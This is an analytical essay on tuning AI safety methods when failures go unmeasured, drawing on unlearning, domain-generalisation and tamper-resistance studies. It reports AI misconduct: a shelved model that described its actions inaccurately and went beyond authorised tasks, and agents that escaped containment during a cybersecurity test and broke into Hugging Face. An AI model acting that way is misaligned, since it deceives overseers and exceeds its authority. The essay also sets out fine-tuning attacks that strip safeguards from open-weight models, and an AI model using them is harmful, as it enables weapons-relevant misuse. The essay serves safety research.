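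Developers can partly get around this by extrapolating. They score how close each response came to a severe failure, rather than recording only whether the system failed. They then fit a line to the highest scores in the test and use it to forecast the highest score among many more inputs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* cites earlier work which found that this often predicts the severity of the worst failures in deployment. This method is a serious objection to the premise that nobody can tune against these failures, because a developer could compare settings by their forecasts without waiting for a severe failure.

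The forecast may go wrong if deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* proposes changing the model instead of the forecasting method, by fine-tuning it to make its worst failures easier to forecast. The paper reports much more accurate forecasts with little or no loss of safety or of performance on the model's main task. But the developer can only fine-tune on the inputs it has, and if none are of the rare kind, it is hard to see how the model could learn to fail predictably on that kind.

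Two events at OpenAI in 2026 illustrate the difference between failures that tests catch and failures they miss. In September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. These failures plainly matter, and OpenAI measured them before any customer had the model.

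The other event came in July, when two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* recounts. OpenAI does not seem to have expected this. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

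There is no public evidence that hyperparameters played a part in either event. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems at OpenAI, said of Astra that there is a trade-off for anything regarding safety and alignment, but a trade-off can have many causes besides a badly chosen setting. The two cases show only that developers can measure some of the failures that matter. The July case also shows that what counts as "before deployment" is unclear. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time, so the test itself caused the damage.

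The premise should therefore be that some important failures will escape measurement before deployment, and that nobody can say in advance which ones. The argument then applies to a method only to the extent that the deployer relies on it to stop such failures. It doesn't apply to a method meant to reduce a known failure that the developer can count at every setting, such as false statements about completed work. Developers also usually learn about a failure they missed once it happens. After July, OpenAI had a record of how its agents had broken out, which it could use to build a test for the next model.

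### Can a stand-in locate the window?

A deployer who cannot measure the unseen failure can tune on a similar one that they can measure. This works if the two failures' ranges of effective hyperparameter settings overlap, but the deployer can't check this without measuring the unseen failure. More tuning on the stand-in doesn't help, because it only locates the stand-in's range more precisely. The lack of a check matters in practice because good unlearning settings reportedly often fail on another model or dataset, and changing the dataset seems like a smaller step than moving from a known failure to an unknown one.

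Hubinger's other work provides a reply. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, he describes deliberately producing examples of dangerous failures to test the measures that should prevent them. These examples are called model organisms, after the mice and other animals in which biologists study a disease before they treat it in people. They let developers measure a failure that nobody has seen occur naturally. A developer who fears hidden deception, for example, can train a small model to deceive, apply the penalty at ten different weights, and see which ones remove the deception.

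A deliberately built failure is only a stand-in for one that arises by accident. Deception trained into a model in a laboratory may take a different form, and the weight that removes it may not remove accidental deception. People also build only the failures they have thought of. Hubinger says his team has to make sure its evaluations cover all the threat models, meaning all the ways things might plausibly go wrong, but he doesn't claim that any list is complete.

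The reply gets stronger with several stand-ins. If a developer builds six rather different kinds of deception and a weight of 0.3 removes all six, it would be a bit surprising if a seventh kind needed a weight of 30. It would be less surprising if the good weights for the six had ranged from 0.01 to 10. So the developer can use a set of stand-ins to estimate where the window is and roughly how wrong that estimate might be. The premise is that no stand-in is good enough, and whether that is true depends on how the error compares with the width of the window.

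### How wide is wide enough?

People usually compare settings by ratios, so a logarithmic scale is the natural one. On a log10 scale, 1 unit is a factor of ten and 0.3 is a factor of about two. Suppose the window extends a distance w on either side of its centre. The deployer aims for the centre but misses by some error, and suppose the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation s. Then

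chance of being inside the window = P(|Z| < w/s)

where Z is a standard normal variable. Only the ratio of w to s appears in the formula. Three cases show what this means:

| Half-width of window (w) | Deployer's error (s) | w/s | Chance of being inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (factor of 1.4 each way) | 0.5 (factor of 3.2) | 0.3 | 24% |
| 1 (factor of 10 each way) | 0.5 (factor of 3.2) | 2 | 95% |
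| 0.15 (factor of 1.4 each way) | 0.05 (factor of 1.1) | 3 | 99.7% |

The first and last rows have the same narrow window. A deployer with a poor idea of where it is will probably miss it, while one with a precise idea will almost always hit it, and will do so more often than a deployer with the wide window and a poor idea of where that is. So a narrow window is not a reason for distrust if the deployer knows where it is. A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* made much the same point about capability, saying there is no strong reason for concern if people can verify that a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail.

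An error of 0.5 is a reasonable assumption. *UnAct* reports that the best threshold for SSD, an existing unlearning method, was 8 on one dataset, 15 on another and 50 on a third. On a log10 scale, these have a standard deviation of about 0.4. Someone who used their average for a fourth dataset should expect a slightly larger error, perhaps 0.47. This estimate is very rough because it uses only three datasets and the best threshold is not necessarily the centre of the window, but it is the right order of magnitude. It also reflects only a change of dataset, and the error might be larger or smaller for a change from a stand-in to an unseen failure.

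The same arithmetic applies to the two claims of robustness. *Beyond Average Safety* found acceptable results across a factor of 20, so its window has a half-width of at least 0.65. With an error of 0.5, a deployer who aimed at the middle of that range would land inside the window at least 81 per cent of the time. The real figure could be much higher, because the sweep did not reach an edge. The stress test in *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* covered a factor of about three in each direction. If a method passed that test but failed just beyond it, the same deployer would have a 68 per cent chance of landing inside the window, which is a weak standard for practical systems.

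The error has two parts. One is the error in finding the window for the stand-in, and the other is the distance between that window and the one for the unseen failure. If they are independent, their squares add:

s² = s²(search) + s²(drift)

Suppose the search error is 0.1 and the drift is 0.4. The total is 0.41, and the chance of being inside a window with a half-width of 0.15 is 28 per cent. If the deployer spends heavily on tuning and eliminates the search error, the total falls to 0.40 and the chance rises to 29 per cent. Spending on more or better stand-ins would help more than spending on a finer search of the old one.

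Narrow windows deserve more suspicion than the formula suggests, because it assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. But stand-ins may well err in one direction, for example because people choose failures that are easy to produce and remove. Suppose the stand-in puts the centre of the window too low by a factor of two, without the deployer knowing. The chance of being inside the wide window in the table then falls from 95 to 91 per cent. For the narrow window whose position the deployer believed they knew precisely, it falls from 99.7 to about 0.1 per cent.

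A deployer therefore needs a more accurate estimate of their own uncertainty when the window is narrow than when it is wide. This is the strongest argument for counting narrowness against a method when nobody has measured the failure. A narrow window is harmless if the estimate of s is sound, but people can only estimate s for an unseen failure from failures they have seen.

How high the chance of proper tuning needs to be depends on the harm a failure could cause. A 95 per cent chance that a spam filter is properly tuned would satisfy almost anybody. But if a safeguard were the only one against an attack that could kill thousands of people, a one-in-twenty chance that it isn't working would be very bad news.

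### Is an unreliable method worth using?

A safety method is usually not the only protection in place. Many developers rely on defence in depth, which means using several protections so that the others can still hold when one fails. Suppose each of two layers fails 20 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail at once 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). Adding the second layer therefore cuts the risk to a fifth, even though nobody would trust that layer alone.

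If the layers always fail together, the risk stays at 20 per cent and the second layer adds nothing. Their failures could overlap in part if a developer tuned both on the same stand-in. Suppose that 10 per cent of the time the stand-in is so misleading that both layers end up outside their windows, and that otherwise each fails independently one time in nine. Each layer still fails 20 per cent of the time, but both fail together 11 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often as two independent layers would.

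Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example, with ten layers of protection that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated. To find out how correlated the failures of real techniques might be, Dung and Mai asked which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven safety techniques. The conditions include a sudden jump in capabilities, a model that learns early in training to pretend to be safe, and AI systems that collude with one another.

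Three techniques shared nearly all their weaknesses. The first was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they like. The second replaces some or all of the human ratings with ratings from an AI system, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai found five of the seven weaknesses in the first technique, and those five plus collusion in the other two. A developer who combines all three gets much less protection than the number of techniques suggests. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining two techniques with different weaknesses. In one, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and in the other, researchers find and adjust a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.

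Dung and Mai reason about techniques without running any experiments, and they call their work highly exploratory. Their table and text don't always agree. For instance, they list iterated amplification in the table as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. These details affect the particular groupings but not the general point about correlation.

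Bad tuning could also make layers fail together, though it is not among their seven conditions. It is an awkward problem because it can link techniques that have nothing else in common. For example, a penalty in the training loss works quite differently from a classifier that screens the finished model's answers. But if a developer has set the penalty's weight and the classifier's threshold on the same 500 examples of bad behaviour, a failure that looks nothing like those examples may get past both. The developer can reduce this risk by tuning each layer on a different stand-in, though the stand-ins may still miss the same failures if the same people thought of them.

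A layer that probably isn't working can still be worth having. The deployer in the first row of the table has a 24 per cent chance of being inside the window. If we assume for simplicity that the method always works inside the window and never works outside it, it fails 76 per cent of the time. If it is added to an independent layer that fails 20 per cent of the time, both fail together about 15 per cent of the time. This reduces the risk by about a quarter, which could justify a method that takes few resources to use.

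That benefit can disappear if the developer tests the first layer less thoroughly because the second is there. Suppose the first layer's failure rate rises from 20 per cent to 27 per cent as a result. Both layers now fail together 20.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the first layer originally failed by itself. The break-even point is a first-layer failure rate of about 26 per cent. A fragile method that does no direct harm can therefore still make a system less safe if the developer trusts it slightly too much.

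## Whether good settings can be found without seeing the failure

Experiments can test two premises of the argument: that finding the range of settings that work requires measuring the failure, and that no proxy locates that range well enough. A researcher tunes a method without access to some failure, then measures that failure to see how well the chosen settings work. Most of these experiments use image classifiers, where the failure is only a wrong label, but in one from 2026, researchers tuned tamper-resistant safeguards against a weak attack and then tested them against a strong one.

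### Image classifiers in unfamiliar domains

A classifier trained on photographs of dogs and guitars may do badly on sketches of them. Researchers call each style or source of images a domain. In domain generalisation, they train a classifier on several domains and hope it will work on a new one. Ordinary training lowers the average error over all the training images. Specialised methods add something else, such as a penalty on features that differ between domains, and researchers have to choose the penalty's weight.

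By 2020 there were more than thirty specialised methods, and some papers did not explain how their authors had chosen the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight of these methods on seven datasets. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest, and chose the settings by three different rules:

- Familiar data: hold back a fifth of each training domain, and choose the setting with the highest accuracy on the pooled images. This assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
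- Leave one domain out: train without each of the training domains in turn, measure accuracy on the missing one, and choose the setting with the best average. This assumes that the step from the known domains to the new one is like the steps between known domains.
- Test domain: choose the setting with the highest accuracy on images from the hidden domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not accept it as a valid way to run a benchmark.

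Leaving one domain out amounts to tuning on a stand-in for the hidden domain. For each method and hidden domain, the researchers drew 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. In total, they trained 45,900 networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Rule for choosing settings | Ordinary training, all datasets | Best specialised method, all datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
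|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No specialised method beat ordinary training's overall average by a full point under any of the rules, so even researchers who tuned on the test domain would have gained little from using a specialised method.

Access to the test domain improved the results of ordinary training by an average of 1.9 points across the seven datasets. It added 6.5 points on Colored MNIST and 5.5 on Terra Incognita, which consists of wildlife photographs from cameras in different places, but changed the result by less than half a point in either direction on four of the others.

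Colored MNIST is a set of artificially coloured handwritten digits. Colour helps to predict the label, but the relation between the two changes from domain to domain, so a classifier that relies on colour can fail badly in a new one. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to prevent this by finding features that lead to the same best classifier in every domain. IRM beat ordinary training by 11.7 points when settings were chosen on the test domain, but lost by 0.2 points when they were chosen on data from the training domains.

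This probably happens because colour often predicts the label well in the training domains. A setting that makes the classifier ignore colour then loses accuracy on familiar images, so the rule rejects it. Collecting more familiar images would only make the rule reject the right setting more reliably. Errors like this, which always go in one direction, do the most harm when the window of good settings is narrow.

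Leaving one domain out for tuning did not solve the problem. IRM scored 36.3 per cent on Colored MNIST, where random guessing between the two labels would score 50. The dataset has only three domains, so holding out one for the final test and another for tuning leaves one to train on, and IRM needs at least two to compare. A developer with only two or three known failures would have the same difficulty.

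Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset built to fool classifiers, and IRM's results on other datasets are very different. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in several visual styles, IRM scored 66.6, 66.7 and 67.2 per cent under the three rules, so choosing settings without the test domain made a difference of at most 0.6 points. When the settings are chosen using the test domain, IRM slightly beats ordinary training in the overall average, but only because of Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, ordinary training is ahead by 1.8 points.

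A small difference between the rules could mean that the familiar data was enough to identify the right setting, or that nearly any setting worked. Average accuracies can't distinguish these explanations, though either would be good for a deployer. Seeing the test domain may also help more than these figures suggest, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz evaluated each method on it only 20 times and did not use it to decide when to stop training.

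"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" concludes that a domain-generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a way of choosing its settings, and that its inventors should supply one. The paper also warns that any rule for choosing settings depends on an assumption about how the new data relates to the old, which nobody can test in advance. An earlier suggestion was to tune on every domain of a different dataset, but the paper says the validity of this depends on how closely the datasets are related.

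### Several shifts at once

That comparison is now six years old. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained over 100,000 models to compare 26 algorithms, including several plain network designs. They used datasets in which every image has labelled attributes, such as an object's shape, colour and size, and created three kinds of distribution shift. In the first, an attribute predicts the label in training but not in testing. In the second, some values of an attribute are rare in training, and in the third they are missing. They also combined these shifts, because a self-driving car in a new country may face unfamiliar weather and driving habits at the same time.

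On these controlled datasets, they chose settings with validation images from the same distribution as the training images, which is the familiar-data rule. The table shows the average accuracy of the standard network ResNet18 and four additions to it. PnD tries to detect and remove misleading correlations, L2D learns to alter the style of the training images, and RandAugment distorts them at random. "Pre-trained" means training started from a network that had already learned from a large collection of images.

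| Method | Controlled datasets, from scratch | Controlled datasets, pre-trained | Real-world datasets, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 alone | 62.4 | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 80.3 | 57.9 |
| PnD | 68.2 | 77.7 | 60.3 |
| L2D | 66.4 | 82.6 | 68.2 |
| RandAugment | 71.5 | 85.3 | 68.3 |

Specialised methods did somewhat better here than in 2020, but which ones helped depended on the circumstances. Excluding simple distortions such as RandAugment, six of 12 specialised methods beat plain ResNet18 on the controlled datasets when training started from scratch. Only three did with pre-training, although nine did on the real-world datasets. PnD went from 5.7 points ahead of ResNet18 to 3.9 points behind it when pre-training was the only change. A developer who compared methods from scratch and then moved to a pre-trained network could therefore have chosen one that performed worse than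 ResNet18.

Jeon and colleagues did not also tune the same methods on the test distribution, so when a method did badly, we can't tell from their results whether it had the wrong settings or would have failed at any setting. They found that misleading correlations were the hardest of the three shifts. In those tests, only 1 per cent of the training and validation images broke the correlation, so a setting that handled such images well would have barely improved the validation score. This fits the explanation for IRM's trouble on Colored MNIST.

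Jeon and colleagues found that a method that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, including kinds its inventors had not designed it for. If this holds more widely, a developer can use known shifts as stand-ins for unseen ones when choosing between methods. But the study compared methods at one chosen setting each, so it doesn't show that known shifts are enough to choose a penalty weight within a method.

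Jeon and colleagues also tested large models that classify images from a written instruction, without further training. The wording of the instruction is a setting too, since somebody chooses it outside training. On simple coloured shapes, LLaVA-1.5 scored 49 per cent with one wording and 86 per cent with another. Tailoring the instruction to the task did not always help. On photographs of clothes, Phi-3.5-vision scored 54 per cent with a tailored question and 83 per cent with a generic instruction. The main comparison used the best result from each model's set of wordings. That amounts to choosing the wording on the test data, which the researchers did not allow for the other algorithms, so a deployer who had to pick a wording in advance should expect lower scores.

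### Unlearning for different models and different goals

In unlearning, the deployer usually has the unwanted material and can check whether it is gone. It is harder to know whether a setting that removed it from one model will work on the next.

Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, tested five unlearning methods on image classifiers of different widths. (Width here means the number of channels or units in each layer, and the narrowest classifiers had about 2 per cent of the standard number.) The inventors of the five methods had tuned them at the standard width. Alon and Dar say that unsuitable settings can severely degrade a method, so they tuned every method again for every width, dataset and goal. They chose the setting with the lowest score on

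score = (1 − λ) × remaining failure + λ × added error

The added error is the increase in the classifier's error rate on validation images, or zero if the rate fell. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the added error counts relative to forgetting. λ belongs to the tuning procedure rather than the unlearning method, so the tuning needs its own hyperparameter.

How the remaining failure is measured depends on the goal. If the goal is privacy, it is the gap between the average loss on the forgotten images and on new images of the same classes, because an attacker can use a gap in either direction to work out which images were in the training data. If the goal is to remove a bias that the forgotten images caused, the classifier should stop giving them their old labels, so the remaining failure is the negative of the error rate on those images, and more errors are always better.

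An invented example shows how much the goal can matter. Suppose that one method has a strong setting and a mild one, with these results:

| | Strong setting | Mild setting |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on forgotten images | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Average loss on forgotten images | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Average loss on new images of the same classes | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Added error | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Score for bias removal (λ = 0.3) | −0.615 | −0.414 |
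| Score for privacy (λ = 0.1) | 2.525 | 0.272 |

The strong setting is better for removing the bias, and the mild one is much better for privacy, although only the definition of failure differs between the two cases. The model, data and method are the same. A deployer who tuned for bias removal and then relied on the result for privacy would have made the forgotten images easy to identify. Both goals are called "unlearning", so a stand-in that shares the real goal's name can still lead a deployer to choose the wrong setting.

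Alon and Dar ran the methods 64,656 times. They tried 173 combinations of settings across the five methods for each classifier of the common ResNet type, and 540 for each classifier of a simpler type. They report how well each method did after tuning, not how much it would have lost with one setting at every width, so these runs do not measure window drift. Their search ranges give only a hint of drift. For the method NegGrad+, they tried learning rates from 0.001 to 0.5 on the ResNets and lower ones, from 0.00005 to 0.1, on the simpler networks. For SCRUB, they tried 0.0005 to 0.01 on the ResNets and higher rates, from 0.001 to 0.1, on the simpler networks. They presumably had reasons for these choices, but a search range is weaker evidence than a list of the settings that won. The SSD thresholds reported in *UnAct* are better evidence that settings drift between datasets.

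Width did change what the tuned methods achieved. Wide classifiers fit their training images almost perfectly, which made those images easier to identify afterwards. Unlearning then brought large gains in privacy, usually with a reasonable loss of accuracy. Narrow classifiers gained much less, and some already had good privacy before unlearning. Tuning on a small model and using the result on a large one would be risky, because a mild setting could look adequate on a model that had memorised little.

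L1 sparsity, one of the five methods, trains only on the images to be kept and pushes as many of the model's parameters as possible towards zero, in the hope of erasing what the model learned from the images to be removed. It failed to remove bias from wide classifiers, even though Alon and Dar chose its settings by measuring bias removal directly. Measuring a failure therefore does not guarantee that any setting will prevent it.

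### A setting that depends on the documents

Some settings can be estimated without measuring the failure. *Learning What to Forget* removes text from language models by suppressing only some of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the unwanted documents. To forget where a person was born, for example, a model should lose the name and the place but keep the words "was born in", which it needs for other sentences. The hyperparameter ρ (rho) sets the share of tokens to suppress.

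The paper's theorem about ρ assumes that the model can suppress all the sensitive tokens together with almost no harm to the text it should keep, and that suppressing any one ordinary token would do noticeably more harm. Under these assumptions, the ideal solution suppresses only sensitive tokens if ρ is no higher than their true share, and it suppresses all of them if ρ equals that share.

Suppose the unwanted documents contain 1,000 tokens, 200 of them sensitive. With ρ at 0.2, the ideal solution suppresses exactly those 200. With ρ at 0.1, it suppresses only 100 of them. With ρ at 0.3, it has to suppress at least 100 ordinary tokens as well. If another set of 1,000 tokens had only 50 sensitive ones, keeping ρ at 0.2 would suppress at least 150 ordinary tokens.

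The right value of ρ therefore changes with the documents, but the deployer could estimate it by marking the sensitive words in a sample of them, without training the model at ten settings and testing what it remembers each time. This is another exception to the premise that finding the window requires measuring the failure.

However, the theorem describes an ideal solution, which the practical method approximates by applying one simple formula to all the tokens. Its guarantee for low values of ρ also protects the model's other abilities, not the person whose data should be removed, since half the sensitive words may remain. The deployer also needs the documents, and has nothing to mark if the unseen failure is a dangerous skill that the model learned from sources nobody has identified.

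### Safeguards tuned on a weak attack

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, come closest to testing the argument directly. They studied safeguards meant to keep an open-weight model refusing harmful requests after an attacker has altered it. They scored the altered model's answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied with a harmful request specifically and convincingly. For most attacks they ran 40 trials with different settings. They then kept the most harmful result among the trials that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10 per cent, because a much less capable model is of little use to an attacker.

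They first attacked 21 models, five of which had extra defences, and at least one attack pushed every model's harmfulness score above 0.74. They then applied seven defences themselves to three models with about 8 billion parameters each, mostly with the settings from the original papers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the defences left the average score under malicious attack within 0.04 of the score without a defence. A fifth, TAR, lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The last two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 0.4 to below 0.1, and the attacks still mostly worked.

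Hossain and colleagues had to depart from the published settings for two defences. SDD had little effect at its original learning rate, so they raised the rate by a factor of 40. CTRL badly damaged the model with 50 passes through its training data, so they cut the number to five. The damage was still severe, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of data did similar damage, so the fault may lie in the settings or the data rather than in CTRL's central idea. Published settings did not always work in a new implementation, which makes it harder to blame the defences themselves for the poor results.

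Several of the defences had been designed for weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues therefore took two of them, Booster and a version of TAR called TAR-V, and gave them a better chance. Booster adds a term to the training loss that reduces how much the model would learn from one step of harmful fine-tuning. TAR-V simulates an attacker's step during training and teaches the model to stay safe after it. The test had three stages:

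1. They limited an attack to 64 training steps, with only 2 per cent harmful examples in its data, and searched for its most damaging settings on the undefended model.
2. They tried 30 combinations of settings for each defence against that one attack, and kept the combination with the lowest harmfulness score.
3. They searched again for the best settings of both the weak attack and a full-strength one, this time against the tuned defence.

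In the full-strength attack, the attacker trained only on harmful examples, for up to 1,024 steps. If each step uses 16 examples, the weak attack includes about 20 harmful examples, while the full-strength attack can use 1,350.

Tuning helped against the weak attack, though unevenly. It cut Booster's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. TAR-V's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also reduced the damage to the model's abilities in five of the six defence-model pairs, even though the search used only the harmfulness score. Under the strong attack, every version, default or tuned, scored 0.82 or higher.

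The 0.07 is more impressive than it looks, because Hossain and colleagues had tuned Booster against one fixed attack, while the attacker in the last stage could choose new settings within the same limits. Booster still resisted the attack on Qwen3-8B, so tuning on one weak attack carried over to other weak attacks. The tuning did not carry over to an attack with 16 times as many steps and 50 times the share of harmful data.

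### Two readings of the failure

This result can be read as support for the argument. Perhaps Booster has settings that would resist the strong attack, but tuning on the weak one as a stand-in did not find them, as the argument predicts.

It is also possible that no setting of these defences resists the strong attack. In that case, failing to find one would not show that the stand-in was flawed. People could reject the defences as too weak, without any argument about tuning.

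The second reading seems more likely on the evidence so far, because both defences prepare the model for a single step of harmful training, while the strong attack can take 1,024 steps. The original TAR simulates 64 steps, and it was the only one of the seven defences to show even a minor benefit at default settings without ruining the model. The number of simulated steps is itself a hyperparameter, and the search for TAR-V did not include it, so there might be working settings that nobody tried.

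The experiment can't settle the matter, because Hossain and colleagues ran the strong attack on only 12 defended models (two defences on three models, each with default and tuned settings). They could learn more, with fairly little compute, by running one fixed strong attack on all 30 versions from their search for each of the six pairs of defence and model, or 180 runs in total. If the attack beat every version, they wouldn't need to tune it further, since a better attack would only do more harm. If it failed against some versions that tuning on the weak attack had ranked low, that would be good evidence that the weak attack had led them to the wrong settings.

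Under either reading, a deployer who saw only the score of 0.07 would wrongly think Qwen3-8B was well protected, and could not discover the mistake from the weak test.

### When a stand-in should transfer

A stand-in is most likely to work when a setting helps with both failures for the same reason. On Office-Home, whatever made a classifier accurate on familiar images apparently also helped on new ones. On Colored MNIST, relying on colour helped on familiar images but hurt on new ones. Before tuning, a deployer can ask whether some shortcut would improve the stand-in score while making the unseen failure worse. In unlearning for privacy, one such shortcut is to make the model as wrong as possible about the forgotten images.

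An attacker who can take 1,024 steps can also stop after 64, so a defence that survives every attack within the larger limit should survive those within the smaller one, but the reverse does not hold. A developer should therefore tune on the strongest attack they can run, even if they expect a weaker one. Doing so may reduce the model's other abilities further or show that no setting works, but it is better to learn that before release.

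If the real failure will certainly be more severe than anything the developer can produce, the developer can tune at several strengths and see whether the best setting changes. If the best penalty weight is 5 against attacks of 16, 32 and 64 steps, there is some reason to expect 5 to remain a good choice against slightly longer attacks. If the best weights are instead 2, 4 and 8, the weight doubles whenever the number of steps doubles, and an attack of 1,024 steps would need a weight of 128 if that trend continued. That is far outside the range of 1 to 20 that Hossain and colleagues searched for Booster's weight. Extrapolating over four doublings from three points is risky, but the trend would at least give the developer a reason not to reuse the setting tuned on the weak attack.

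Developers can also estimate the deployer's error using failures they already know. With six kinds of attack, they can tune on five, test on the sixth, and repeat until each kind has been held out once. The errors on the held-out kinds provide the estimate. This method needs more variety than the three domains of Colored MNIST, and it will underestimate the deployer's error if the real failure differs from the six kinds more than they differ from one another.

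## When the settings that matter are not the deployer's to choose

Hossain and colleagues could choose Booster's penalty weight, but whether a safeguard works can depend on settings that no defender controls. An attacker chooses the data, the learning rate, the random seed and how long to train. A customer who fine-tunes a model for an honest purpose chooses them too, and a user chooses the wording of the prompt.

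"Tune it better" is a weaker answer to this kind of sensitivity. Let S(h, a) be the safety score when the deployer chooses settings h and somebody else makes choices a. Against an attacker who tries many options and keeps the most harmful result, the best score that the deployer can guarantee is

maxₕ minₐ S(h, a), for all a in A

where A is the set of choices open to the attacker. Tuning helps if some h protects against everything in A. If every h fails against something in A, tuning cannot fix the problem, even for a deployer who can measure every failure perfectly.

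Honest customers don't search for the most harmful settings, so the average over their likely choices matters more than the worst case. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) call this an average-case safety problem, and the attacker's version a worst-case security problem, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

### The same attack with five random seeds

Qi and colleagues retested two safeguards for open-weight models. The first, RepNoise (representation noising), trains a model to make its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise, with the aim of leaving an attacker nothing to recover. Its inventors reported that a protected model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They tested three learning rates in their main evaluation and acknowledged that high ones could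 break the defence.

The inventors' code presented the training examples in a fixed order and always took the model's most probable next word, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the released model, code, data, settings and scoring, and changed only the order of the examples, shuffling them and running each attack five times with different random seeds.

The inventors' reported scores fell within the range of the five runs, and Qi and colleagues reproduced them by removing the randomness. But the range was wide, and at two of the three learning rates the most harmful run scored almost as high as attacks on the same model without RepNoise. The original result was correct for one ordering of the data, but an attacker can use a different one.

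Repetition helps an attacker a great deal. If an attack works with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an attack works one time in five. A researcher who runs it once has an 80 per cent chance of seeing the defence hold, while an attacker who runs it ten times has an 89 per cent chance of breaking it. To keep an attacker with 100 attempts below a 5 per cent chance of success, the developer would need each attempt to succeed less than about one time in 2,000. Showing that with the usual 95 per cent confidence would take almost 6,000 failed attacks in a row.

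When Qi and colleagues replaced the inventors' training program with a widely used one, the attacks succeeded more consistently, and RepNoise gave no more protection than having no defence. The attacker chooses both the random seed and the training code, which are on Recht's list of hyperparameters, and both affected whether RepNoise seemed to work.

### TAR and the trouble with averages

The second safeguard was TAR, one of the seven defences in the TamperBench experiment. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) use it mainly to stop a model from regaining knowledge that could help someone build weapons. They first scramble the model's representations of that knowledge, then train the model against simulated attacks. They measure success with WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

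Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the biosecurity version of TAR, which scored about 25 per cent before any attack. In the original evaluation, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45 per cent. Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five seeds, and the best run of each exceeded 60 per cent, close to the undefended model's score. The original results again fell within the range of the new ones. Tamirisa and colleagues had also repeated their attacks with different seeds, but Qi and colleagues found possible faults in the released code that could have kept the data in the same order regardless of the seed.

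Even without the new runs, the average score leaves out a lot of information. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, so lower is safer. The data are the published results of Tamirisa and colleagues, who tried 26 attacks in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other two subjects.

| Subject | No defence | TAR, average over all attacks | TAR, most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
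| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 35.2 | 68 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.1 | 38 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 28.6 | 36 |

In biosecurity, the most successful attack recovered about 95 per cent of the gap between guessing and the undefended model's score, although the average across attacks suggests that TAR preserved most of the protection. In the other two subjects, the most successful attack recovered a little over half of the gap, so TAR gave some protection there against every attack on the list. Each of these figures is an average over three seeds, and the best single runs may have scored higher.

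An average also depends on how many versions of each attack the tester includes. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks in the 2024 preprint on TAR were variants of one approach on one dataset. They also noted, in the earlier version of their paper (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), that the most effective family of attacks made up only two of the 28. Adding more variants that fail would lower the average further without making the model harder to attack.

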